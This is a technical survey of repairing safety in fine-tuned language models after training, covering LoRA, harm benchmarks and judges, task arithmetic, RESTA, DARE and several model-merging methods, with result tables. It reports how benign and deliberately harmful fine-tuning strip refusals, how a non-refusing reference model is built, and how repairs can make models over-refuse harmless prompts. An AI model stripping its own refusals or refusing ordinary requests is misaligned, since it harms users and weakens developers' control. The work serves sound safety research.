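# Keeping task accuracy and safety when a fine-tuned language model is repaired after training

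## How fine-tuning weakens safety, and how the trade-off is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Further training on instructions, example answers and human preferences turns the base model into a chat or instruct model, which answers questions but refuses harmful requests, such as for help with a robbery. This aligned model is the usual starting point for building a model for a particular job. A hospital group or software firm then trains it on its own examples, which makes it more accurate at that job.

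Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when every example in the new data is harmless. A post-hoc repair tries to restore them by changing the model's weights after training. Such repairs often lose some of the accuracy that fine-tuning gained, so an evaluation has to measure both safety and accuracy.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning works from pairs of a prompt and the answer the trainer wants. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the aim as finding a change Δθ to the aligned weights θ that minimises

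Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the wanted answer. The sum contains only the new examples. A change that makes the answers to maths problems more probable lowers it, whatever the same change does to the model's response to a request for malware.

Changing every weight takes a lot of memory, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction to add to it. If W has d rows and k columns, the correction is ΔW = AB, where A is d × r, B is r × k, and the rank r is a small number such as 8. (This order follows *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), a selective merging method; *LoRA* writes the product as BA.) One factor starts at random values and the other at zero, so the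 product is zero and training begins from exactly the aligned model.

A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, the two factors have 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 entries, or 0.39 per cent as many. When training ends, the user can multiply the factors and add the result to W, so the model runs no slower than before. The method is useful for repair because it keeps all the changes from fine-tuning in a few small matrices, separate from the aligned weights. A later step can shrink, project or blend these small matrices.

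### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary instruction data. They used Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday requests with helpful answers, and, for Llama only, LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images. They trained for one pass through the data in each run, and for Llama they updated all the weights using the officially recommended batch size and learning rate. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests under the same system prompt, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

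| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Deliberate attacks do far more damage. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples took the same two models to 91.8 and 80.0 per cent. But the benign users in the table had no reason to check for a loss of safety. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the safety loss worse, while extra passes through the data did not reliably do so.

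This experiment did not measure any benefit from fine-tuning. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, repeated the Alpaca run on Llama-2 and found that the model had not become better at following instructions, so there was no gain to weigh against the harm. They then trained Llama-2 on school mathematics and found a trade-off between accuracy and safety. With a plain chat template, accuracy rose from 20.32 to 33.39 per cent, but the share of 400 harmful requests that drew a fully harmful answer also rose, from 2.75 to 11.00 per cent.

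Later work has found the effect in newer models, though unevenly. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Among the seven chat models in their main LoRA grid, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, whereas school mathematics and medical exam questions mostly left refusals within a few points of the aligned model, except in OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26, so if one repair looks 3 points safer than another in a single run, the seed may be the reason.

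Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much steeper fall in safety in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Up to 85.7 per cent of harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning on only 100 benign examples, while accuracy on a science quiz fell by about 10 per cent. LoRA reduced this early loss of safety in their tests, but it protected less as the training data grew.

Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning on harmless examples might weaken safety because the model forgets its safety training, or because being helpful conflicts with being harmless. Cao and colleagues tested the first explanation with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on each aligned model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still worked almost perfectly in all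 138 versions, even in a model that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. A few positions later, just before the answer begins, the activations for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found that forcing the answer to open with a stock refusal phrase could halve the attack success rate without changing the weights. Both results are encouraging for repair, since the model seems to still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even though this distinction now has less effect on its answers. However, Cao and colleagues make no causal claim and leave open whether the surviving signal can help restore refusals.

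### What an unchanged procedure covers

In the strict sense, making a model safe without changing the fine-tuning procedure means keeping the data, training program and settings the same and repairing the weights afterward. In a looser sense, the training program stays the same but the user adds safety examples to the data.

SafeInstruct is the standard method of the loose kind. Later papers use this name for the recipe in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 hostile questions from a public collection, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as instructions and write safe responses, mostly refusals, and checked the responses by hand. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions and trained as usual. Between 500 and 1,000 pairs were enough to make the models' answers substantially less harmful.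 This experiment added refusals to models that had no safety training. Djuhera and colleagues instead use the same data to preserve refusals in an aligned model during task training, and in their experiments SafeInstruct is the strongest competing method to their own.

Safety examples protect best against requests that resemble them. When Lyu and colleagues mixed Bianchi's safety data into the mathematics training, the attack rate on their 400 direct requests fell from 11.00 to 0.25 per cent. They also wrote 100 prompts that begin like a school maths problem and end with a harmful request. The aligned model failed on 4 per cent of these, the fine-tuned model on 22 per cent, and the model with the added safety examples on 14 per cent. Qi and colleagues also found that safety examples reversed only part of the increase in harmfulness. Adding 250 to 1,000 of them to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's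 harmfulness rate from 31.8 per cent to around 20, compared with 5.5 before any fine-tuning.

The reasons for leaving training unchanged are mostly practical. Many teams use standard open-source libraries, and Djuhera and colleagues argue that defences with custom training algorithms are hard to fit into them and require specialist knowledge. Customers of a hosted service have even less control. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, they could set only the number of passes through the data. Such customers can add safety examples, but only the provider holds the weights and can edit them. Someone who receives a fine-tuned model from another team may have neither the data nor the budget to train it again, which leaves only the strict kind of repair. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* that editing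 weights requires the fine-tuned model plus aligned or base versions for reference and finishes in seconds, while constrained retraining requires the original training data and hours of computation.

Defences that alter training intervene at every step. For example, *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects each weight update into directions that barely affect the model's outputs on harmful prompts, and adds a penalty when safety-related internal features change. Such defences can prevent damage, but only someone who controls the training loop can use them.

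### Task sets, harmful prompts and judges

GSM8K is one of two task sets that recur in the work on repair. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, including 1,319 in the standard test split. An invented example in the same style is "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. How many rolls are left?" Exact-match scoring gives credit only for the correct answer, 27.

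PubMedQA is a set of questions about biomedical research. The model reads a study's abstract with the conclusion removed and answers yes, no or maybe. An invented example is "Does a daily twenty-minute walk lower resting heart rate in retired office workers?", paired with a summary of a small trial. The usual test set has 500 expert-labeled questions.

The size of each test set limits how precisely we can compare methods. At 75 per cent accuracy, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.9 on PubMedQA. Two models that answer the same questions share part of that noise, so comparing them can be somewhat more precise, but a half-point lead on PubMedQA is a difference of only two or three questions.

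Researchers commonly measure safety with two sets of prompts, HEx-PHI and DirectHarm4 (DirectHarm for short). Qi and colleagues built HEx-PHI from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI, with 30 requests in each of 11 prohibited categories. Lyu and colleagues wrote the 400 prompts in DirectHarm because AdvBench, an older set of 520 direct requests, missed much of the damage from fine-tuning. The mathematics model gave harmful answers to 11.00 per cent of the DirectHarm prompts but only 0.26 per cent of those in AdvBench. DirectHarm concentrates on four categories in which fine-tuned models had tended to fail, so it detects a loss of safety well but gives a poor estimate of how often a typical user would get a harmful answer.

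This affects how to interpret the mild effect of mathematics training in Cao and colleagues' results. They took their harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, and used 1,600 training examples in each run. Lyu and colleagues trained on the GSM8K training problems six times over, more than 40,000 examples in all. Newer models may well be more robust, but lighter training and easier prompts could account for some of the difference.

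A second language model usually judges the answers, because there are thousands of them, too many to read by hand. Djuhera and colleagues use Llama Guard 3, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that labels each answer safe or unsafe. Their harmfulness score is the share of answers labelled unsafe. They repeated the scoring with ShieldGemma, a Google model for the same purpose, and saw consistent trends. Cao and colleagues had two judges from different model families label every answer. The judges agreed on whether the fine-tuned model had complied for 98.7 per cent of answers from LoRA models and 93.3 per cent of answers from fully fine-tuned models, though no human checked the labels.

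Scores from different studies may not be comparable, even when scores within one study agree. Lyu and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues both trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K for six epochs (full passes through the data) at the same learning rate, and tested it on DirectHarm. Lyu and colleagues counted only responses that GPT-4 gave its highest harm grade, and got 11.00 per cent. Djuhera and colleagues counted every response that Llama Guard flagged, and got 27.80 per cent. The prompt template can matter as much as the judge. When Lyu and colleagues put a safety instruction before each test prompt, without changing their mathematics model's weights, its score fell from 11.00 to 1.08 per cent. A harmfulness score therefore depends on the template, prompt set and judge as well as the model, and comparisons are of little use for assessing a repair unless they hold those three fixed.

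### Two ratios and a curve

Raw scores are hard to compare across models that start with different accuracy and harmfulness, but two ratios help. "Gain kept" is the repaired model's accuracy gain over the aligned model, divided by the unrepaired fine-tuned model's gain over the same model. "Safety loss undone" is the fall in harmfulness after the repair, divided by the rise that fine-tuning caused.

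Suppose an aligned model scores 60 per cent on a task and gives unsafe answers to 5 per cent of harmful prompts. Fine-tuning raises these figures to 72 and 25 per cent, and a repair then lowers them to 69 and 9 per cent. The repair keeps (69 − 60) / (72 − 60) = 75 per cent of the accuracy gain and undoes (25 − 9) / (25 − 5) = 80 per cent of the safety loss. The first ratio exceeds 100 per cent if the repaired model is more accurate than the fine-tuned one, and the second does if it is safer than the aligned one. Either ratio can also be negative.

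The ratios become unreliable when fine-tuning changed little. If it added only 2 points of accuracy, a one-point difference after repair, or five questions on PubMedQA, changes the share of the gain kept by 50 percentage points. That share also depends on the prompt used to measure the starting score, because part of the gain may only be recovery from a bad prompt. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the untouched Llama-2 solved 20.32 per cent of GSM8K with the plain template but 6.52 per cent with the recommended safety prompt. Fine-tuning raised both scores to between 33 and 34 per cent. A repair that ended at 30 per cent would have kept 74 per cent of the gain measured from the first starting score and 87 per cent measured from the second.

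A single pair of ratios also describes a repair at only one chosen strength. Nearly every repair has a strength setting, such as the weight in an average of two models or the threshold for choosing which layers to change. At zero strength, the fine-tuned model is unchanged. As the strength increases, harmfulness usually falls, and accuracy eventually falls too. One method therefore produces a series of models, which form a curve when plotted with accuracy on one axis and harmfulness on the other.

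One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and safety and better on one of them. Suppose one method reaches 70 per cent accuracy with 10 per cent harmful answers, and a second reaches 67 per cent accuracy with 6 per cent harmful answers. Neither result dominates the other. But if a stronger setting of the first method gives 68 per cent accuracy with 6 per cent harmful answers, that result dominates the second method's. For one method to dominate another across settings, it must be at least as accurate at every level of harmfulness and more accurate at some. Results from one tuned setting per method are not enough to establish this, and the comparison is even weaker if that setting was chosen because it did best on the test prompts.

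Stopping fine-tuning early is a simple alternative to repair. Lyu and colleagues tracked their models through training and found that accuracy and harmfulness generally rose together, so stopping at different points produces a curve of trade-offs between accuracy and safety. A repair that only matches this curve may be more convenient than stopping early, but it gives no better trade-off.

### Models that refuse too much

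A model that refuses every request has a harmfulness score of zero. Its GSM8K accuracy would also be zero, so a task score is enough to detect this extreme case. But a task score can fail to detect a model that solves maths problems and refuses harmless questions about topics that sound dangerous.

Bianchi and colleagues found that their own method, adding safety examples to the training data, could make a model too cautious. They tested it on 50 safe prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds. With 2,000 added safety examples, more than half of the model's responses showed what they call exaggerated safety. Its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it scored 77.09 per cent, compared with 77.16 per cent without safety examples. Steady scores on knowledge or reading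 tests are therefore not evidence that a repair has preserved ordinary helpfulness.

Seth and colleagues' main safety score averages refusal rates over seven sets of prompts. It excludes OR-Bench Hard-1k, a set of harmless requests with alarming wording, and they report the refusal rate on that set separately as an error. They still warn against treating a higher average as certification. Aligned models already tend to refuse some of the OR-Bench requests, so a repaired model's refusal rate on them should be compared with the aligned model's. If the repair raises that rate above the aligned model's, part of its safety score came at the expense of answering harmless requests, which neither GSM8K nor DirectHarm measures.

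## 2024: Adding a safety vector or merging with the aligned model

Two kinds of repair published in 2024 need only arithmetic on the weights of trained models. One adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model's weights, and the other averages those weights with the aligned model's. The first applies task arithmetic, a technique from 2022. The second follows separate, earlier work in which researchers averaged the weights of computer-vision models from before and after fine-tuning.

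### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated the change that fine-tuning makes to a model as a vector, with one number for each weight. If θ₀ is the model before fine-tuning and θ_F the model afterwards, the task vector is

τ = θ_F − θ₀.

Adding λτ to a model of the same architecture moves it towards the task, and subtracting λτ moves it away. Adding λτ to θ₀ with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. λ was chosen by testing several values on held-out validation data.

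One of their experiments resembles the later safety repairs. They trained a copy of GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, on toxic internet comments until 57 per cent of its output was toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which moved the model's weights in the opposite direction from the toxic training. The share of toxic output fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a passage, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size had no effect on either score. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments worked less well, leaving 1.8 per cent of output toxic and raising perplexity to 17.2.

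Vectors for different tasks also combined well. Adding the vectors for two image-recognition tasks produced a single model that averaged 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of two specialised models. With all eight tasks, the figure was 91.2 per cent. Ilharco and colleagues found that most of these vectors were nearly at right angles to one another and speculated that this limits interference. All their models started from the same pre-trained weights, and high learning rates hurt the combined models more than the individual ones.

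### RESTA

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied this arithmetic to lost refusals. Their method, RESTA (REstoring Safety through Task Arithmetic), starts from a simple model of the damage. Let θ_A be the aligned model, u the useful shift that teaches the task, and s a safety vector. They assume that fine-tuning produces

θ_F = θ_A + u − λs,

where λ is a positive number that measures how far training moved the model in the unsafe direction. The repair adds γ times the safety vector:

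θ_R = θ_F + γs = θ_A + u − (λ − γ)s.

If γ equals λ, the last term is zero and only the useful shift remains. If λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, a residue of −0.3s also remains. If γ is 1.2 instead, the model overshoots the point where the damage cancels by 0.4s and may refuse too much.

The equation is true for any vector s, because u can be whatever remains. The method depends on the stronger assumption that u contains the task skill and s contains the lost safety, with little overlap. Nobody observes λ directly, so the user has to choose γ by trial.

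Bhardwaj and colleagues computed s by training a copy of the aligned model to stop refusing while staying otherwise helpful, then subtracting the copy's weights from those of the aligned model. Subtracting an earlier version without safety training would have captured helpfulness as well as safety, because alignment training usually teaches both together. The researchers made one safety vector for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning, and reused each across every task. RESTA is therefore close to the GPT-2 experiment in that it subtracts a task vector for unsafe behaviour, but it does so from a model that has since learned something else.

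RESTA also has a variant that thins out the fine-tuning changes before adding the safety vector. It uses DARE (Drop And REscale), which Yu and colleagues had introduced in 2023 after finding that many fine-tuned models work almost as well without most of their changes. DARE sets each entry of the task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1 − p). For an entry δ,

δ′ = 0 with probability p, and δ′ = δ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p.

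The average value of δ′ is still δ. At p = 0.3, DARE removes about three changes in ten and increases the others by 43 per cent. It therefore adds noise to the update without shrinking it on average, so there is little reason to expect it to restore safety by itself. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that fewer changes leave more room for the safety vector to act.

### RESTA's own tests

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on each of five datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning: Chinese, Hindi and English versions of Alpaca, a set of coding instructions, and GSM8K. They kept p at 0.3 and γ at 0.5 throughout. GPT-4 judged the answers to harmful questions from three existing collections and from CATQA, a set of 550 questions that the team wrote for the study.

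Averaged over the three existing collections and five tasks, the repair reduced harmfulness from 18.6 to 5.1 per cent in models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 9.2 to 1.5 per cent in fully fine-tuned models. The aligned model scored about 1.5 per cent. The LoRA result includes DARE, and the average after repair is 6.2 per cent without it. The published averages for full fine-tuning seem slightly too low, since the fifteen individual scores average 10.9 per cent before the repair and 2.0 per cent after it without DARE. This discrepancy changes the size of the effect very little.

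Scores were higher on CATQA. RESTA lowered the LoRA models' score from 33.6 per cent to 13.2, and adding DARE lowered it to 12.2, compared with 2.2 for the aligned model. DARE alone lowered it only to 31.5, so the safety vector accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Some CATQA questions were used to make the less safe reference model, so the three outside collections are a fairer test of whether the vector generalises.

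The repair transferred only partly to other languages. On a Chinese translation of CATQA, the LoRA models tuned on Chinese and English data averaged 55.1 per cent before the repair and 37.8 per cent after it. The aligned model scored 15.3 per cent. The repair undid 44 per cent of the safety loss on the Chinese questions, compared with 65 per cent on the English ones.

The table gives the task scores, in per cent.

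| Task and test set | Aligned | LoRA | LoRA + RESTA | LoRA + RESTA + DARE | Full | Full + RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, XCOPA | 61.40 | 65.00 | 64.20 | 63.00 | 65.80 | 65.80 |
| Hindi, XNLI | 35.62 | 41.49 | 40.64 | 40.72 | 43.17 | 42.97 |
| English, COPA | 87.00 | 90.00 | 89.00 | 89.00 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
| Code, HumanEval | 11.59 | 15.85 | 14.63 | 15.24 | 18.29 | 17.68 |
| Maths, GSM8K | 22.74 | 26.38 | 26.38 | 25.47 | 31.39 | 31.84 |

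Bhardwaj and colleagues report that RESTA lowered the fine-tuned model's task score by an average of 2.41 per cent with LoRA and 0.47 per cent with full fine-tuning. These are percentages of the whole score, most of which the aligned model already had, so the loss is larger as a share of what fine-tuning gained. The five LoRA gains total 20.4 points, and RESTA lost 3.9 of them, keeping 81 per cent. Adding DARE lowered this to 74 per cent. With full fine-tuning, RESTA kept 99 per cent of the gain.

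The results were best for school mathematics. With LoRA, harmfulness on CATQA fell from 31.1 to 10.5 per cent while GSM8K accuracy stayed at 26.38 per cent. With full fine-tuning, harmfulness fell from 12.9 to 1.8 per cent, slightly below that of the aligned model, and accuracy rose by 0.45 points, or about six questions. Some of the other differences are just as small, such as the 1.22-point drop on HumanEval, which is two programming problems out of 164.

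Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ for one task, the Chinese data. Accuracy stayed close to its original level up to γ = 1, by which point safety had reached the level of the aligned model. However, fine-tuning had gained only about four points on this task, so even losing a large share of that gain would have been hard to see. They also did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, which could have shown whether the vector made the model too cautious.

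### Why moving the weights costs accuracy

A repair can cost accuracy even when the safety vector has nothing to do with the task. Fine-tuning searches for weights at which the task loss is low, and any later edit moves the model away from them. For a small move γd in a direction d, the loss L changes approximately as

L(θ + γd) ≈ L(θ) + γgᵀd + ½γ²dᵀHd.

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how quickly those slopes change. At an optimum the gradient is zero. The middle term disappears, and the move raises the loss by about

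½γ²dᵀHd.

The quantity dᵀHd measures how sharply the task loss curves upwards along d. If it equals 4, the loss rises by ½ × 0.25 × 4 = 0.5 at γ = 0.5, and by 2 at γ = 1. When the loss is the average negative log-probability per token, a rise of 0.5 multiplies the typical probability of a correct token by e^−0.5, or 0.61, and a rise of 2 multiplies it by 0.14. If dᵀHd is only 0.1, the same two values of γ raise the loss by 0.0125 and 0.05, and the probability falls by about 1 and 5 per cent.

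Doubling the repair strength therefore quadruples the damage to task performance. A weak repair can look harmless while a stronger one does obvious damage, so a good result at γ = 0.5 is little evidence that γ = 1 will work. The formula is only an approximation for small changes, and it may not hold for a large edit.

The curvature also depends on the direction. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes wide, flat basins, where weights can move far with little rise in loss, and sharp minima, where even a small move is harmful. An ideal safety vector would point in a direction that is flat for the task and steep for refusals. Being at right angles to the task vector does not guarantee this, because the rise in task loss at an optimum depends on d and H, not on the task vector.

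If fine-tuning stopped away from the optimum, however, the gradient is not zero, and an edit that happens to point downhill can improve the model on the task. For example, with dᵀHd = 4 as before but gᵀd = −1.5, a repair at γ = 0.5 lowers the task loss by 0.25 (−0.75 + 0.5 = −0.25), while one at γ = 1 raises it by 0.5 (−1.5 + 2 = +0.5). The loss falls most, by 0.28, at γ = 1.5/4 = 0.375.

Overfitting has the same effect. An overfitted model may be at the minimum of its training loss, but the loss on new questions is lowest at other weights, often closer to where training started. The gradient of the loss on new questions is therefore not zero, and moving back a little can raise test accuracy. Even adding an unrelated vector sometimes helps. Ilharco and colleagues searched 427 public models for a vector to add to each of four fine-tuned text classifiers, choosing by validation score, and raised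 average performance from 78.1 to 78.6.

A repair that raises accuracy may therefore not have avoided the trade-off between accuracy and safety. It may have corrected a fine-tuning run that was too long, too short or too noisy, and a better run might have reached the same accuracy without repair. A fair comparison would tune the settings for fine-tuning as carefully as those for the repair.

### Averaging the fine-tuned and aligned models

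Merging with the aligned model needs no safety vector and no less safe reference. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, take a weighted average of the models before and after fine-tuning:

θ_M = (1 − w)θ_A + wθ_F.

The merged model is the fine-tuned model at w = 1 and the aligned model at w = 0. Since θ_F = θ_A + τ, the formula simplifies to θ_M = θ_A + wτ, so merging shrinks the task vector to w times its original size. For a model trained with LoRA, a user can get the same result by multiplying the LoRA update by w.

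Merging with the aligned model shrinks the useful and harmful parts of the update equally. In the notation of RESTA, the merged model is θ_A + w(u − λs), so halving the unsafe shift also halves the useful one. Because of curvature, however, a merge that undoes half the safety loss gives up less than half the task gain.

Suppose the task loss is quadratic, with its minimum at the fine-tuned model. The merged model is (1 − w)τ away from that minimum, so its loss is higher by ½(1 − w)²τᵀHτ. At w = 0 this equals the whole improvement from fine-tuning. The merge therefore keeps a share 1 − (1 − w)² of the improvement, which is 75 per cent at w = 0.5 and 91 per cent at w = 0.7. If harmfulness were also quadratic, with its minimum at the aligned model, it would rise as w², and an equal average would undo 75 per cent of the safety loss. Accuracy and refusal rates do not change this regularly, but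 the calculation shows how a plain average can preserve much of both safety and task skill without separating them.

The argument needs both models to lie in the same bowl. Two networks trained from different random starts may use their internal units in different orders, and averaging them then mixes unrelated features. Fine-tuned versions of one model keep the same order. Song and Zheng give a bound for an equal average of two models, which says that its loss exceeds the mean of the two original losses by at most

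(M/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where M is an upper limit on the curvature in any direction. Models that have moved less from a shared start are closer together, so the bound is tighter. However, it compares the merge with the mean of the two models. The aligned model has a higher task loss than the fine-tuned one, so a merge could satisfy the bound and still lose half of what fine-tuning gained.

### What Farn and colleagues found

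Farn and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use. They trained each combination of model and task with LoRA under three random seeds and averaged the results. For the merge, they tried w from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value with the best validation score on the task. They chose w without using harmful prompts, so the safety scores are a fair test of the chosen setting. WildGuard, an open safety classifier, judged the models' answers to prompts from AdvBench and HEx-PHI.

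The table shows some of their results for the linear merge. Task scores are percentages, except for the medical advice score, which measures how closely the wording resembles a reference answer and is multiplied by 100 here. Harm is the share of HEx-PHI prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Model and task | Task: aligned | Task: fine-tuned | Task: merged | Harm: aligned | Harm: fine-tuned | Harm: merged |
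|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 61.30 | 67.84 | 69.23 | 1.22 | 12.41 | 6.38 |
| Llama-3-8B, medical | 52.42 | 57.11 | 57.38 | 1.22 | 38.85 | 4.06 |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 71.63 | 74.19 | 75.32 | 1.22 | 11.67 | 4.27 |
| Gemma-2-2B, code | 51.96 | 52.63 | 53.04 | 0.00 | 5.76 | 3.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 24.16 | 65.94 | 66.96 | 9.09 | 17.88 | 12.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 52.71 | 57.51 | 57.21 | 9.09 | 12.42 | 11.11 |

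In five of these six rows, the merged model beat the fine-tuned model on the task and was also safer. Merging recovered 92 per cent of the lost safety for Llama-3 on medical advice, 54 per cent for Llama-3 on reasoning and 39 per cent for Qwen on medical advice. A user who cared more about safety could have chosen a smaller w, since the results changed smoothly with w.

Merging may have raised accuracy because the fine-tuned weights were not the best ones for the test. The reasoning models were trained on one collection and tested on another, Big Bench Hard, so the best weights for the training data need not have been the best for the test. The weights may also not have settled, because for these three tasks Farn and colleagues reported models after 500 steps of a run planned for three passes through the data. Memorisation of training examples is an unlikely explanation, since 500 steps of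 eight examples each is less than half of one pass through the 9,000 training examples.

Farn and colleagues found that dropout and weight decay, two ordinary ways of restraining training, did not match the merge on safety. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay pulls weights towards zero. For Llama-3 on reasoning, harmfulness was 36.0 per cent with dropout and 30.7 per cent with weight decay, compared with 12.4 per cent for the plain fine-tuned model. These two methods too had been tuned only for task score.

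Fine-tuning had also made Llama-3 worse at following precise instructions, such as limits on length or format, and merging brought its score back close to the aligned model's. Developers of specialised models use merging to recover lost abilities too. In *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025), five medical models lost some of their general abilities in training, so the developers merged each with the original instruct model, using validation data to choose a proportion of 10, 25 or 50 per cent.

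Resemblance to a reference answer is a weak measure of medical advice, because an answer can closely match the reference and still give the wrong dose. Some combinations of model and task had no safety loss to repair. After training on code, for example, Qwen gave harmful answers to 7.98 per cent of HEx-PHI prompts, fewer than before the training. Farn and colleagues tested only models with at most 9 billion parameters and did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

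### SLERP and TIES

There are other ways to combine two sets of weights. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) follows an arc between two vectors rather than a straight line. If Ω is the angle between vectors a and b, and t runs from 0 to 1, the result is

[sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω] a + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω] b.

SLERP interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line to preserve vector length. For two vectors of length 1 at right angles, the midpoint of the line has length 0.71, while the midpoint of the arc has length 1. When the angle is small, the arc and the line are almost the same. The weights of an aligned model and its LoRA fine-tune usually differ by a very small angle, so SLERP should behave much like a plain average.

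It did in most of Farn and colleagues' tests. But for Llama-3 on medical advice, SLERP left harmfulness at 24.3 per cent and DARE at 23.4 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for the linear merge. This gap is probably due more to the chosen value of w than to the merging formula. Each method used the w with the best validation score, and a slightly higher task score may have led to a w for SLERP that kept the merged model much closer to the fine-tuned one. Comparing the methods at equal task accuracy would settle the question.

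TIES addresses conflicts among several task vectors. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) summarises it as trimming the smallest changes and then resolving disagreements about sign. For each weight, TIES chooses the sign with the larger total and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose three models change one weight by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1. A plain average gives +0.2, while TIES discards the negative change and gives +0.35. When a user merges only an aligned model and a fine-tuned version of it, there is one task vector and no disagreement, so only the trimming matters.

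The best merging method may also depend on how long the models were fine-tuned. *Are We Merging the Right Models?* compares five merging methods on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, across five areas including mathematics and safety. Simple averaging worked best with under-trained models, while TIES, with or without DARE, worked best with overfitted ones.

### Aligning experts built from a base model

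Many specialised models never pass through safety training. Their developers start from a base model and continue training it on medical or financial text. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, proposed MergeAlign for this case. With θ_B as the base model, θ_D as the domain expert and θ_A as the aligned model built from the same base, the method forms two vectors and adds both:

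τ_D = θ_D − θ_B,  τ_A = θ_A − θ_B,

θ_M = θ_B + τ_D + τ_A.

The last line equals θ_D + τ_A, so MergeAlign has the same form as RESTA with a strength of 1. Its safety vector is the full difference between the aligned and base models, so it mixes helpfulness with safety, which Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted to avoid. For an expert with no general instruction training, the extra helpfulness may be useful.

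Thakkar and colleagues tested a medical and a financial expert model, both built from Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the aligned model. They measured task skill on five datasets in each field. They measured safety on two sets of prompts, including 3,021 from BeaverTails, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the BeaverTails answers. The table shows the share of BeaverTails answers judged safe, so higher is better in every column.

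| Model | Medicine, average | PubMedQA | Medicine, safe | Finance, average | Finance, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 51.59 | 59.8 | 70.87 | 68.91 | 70.87 |
| Domain expert | 61.37 | 68.9 | 67.80 | 74.47 | 79.70 |
| Aligned | 58.07 | 63.5 | 99.30 | 70.84 | 99.30 |
| SLERP | 62.20 | 71.4 | 95.46 | 73.24 | 96.25 |
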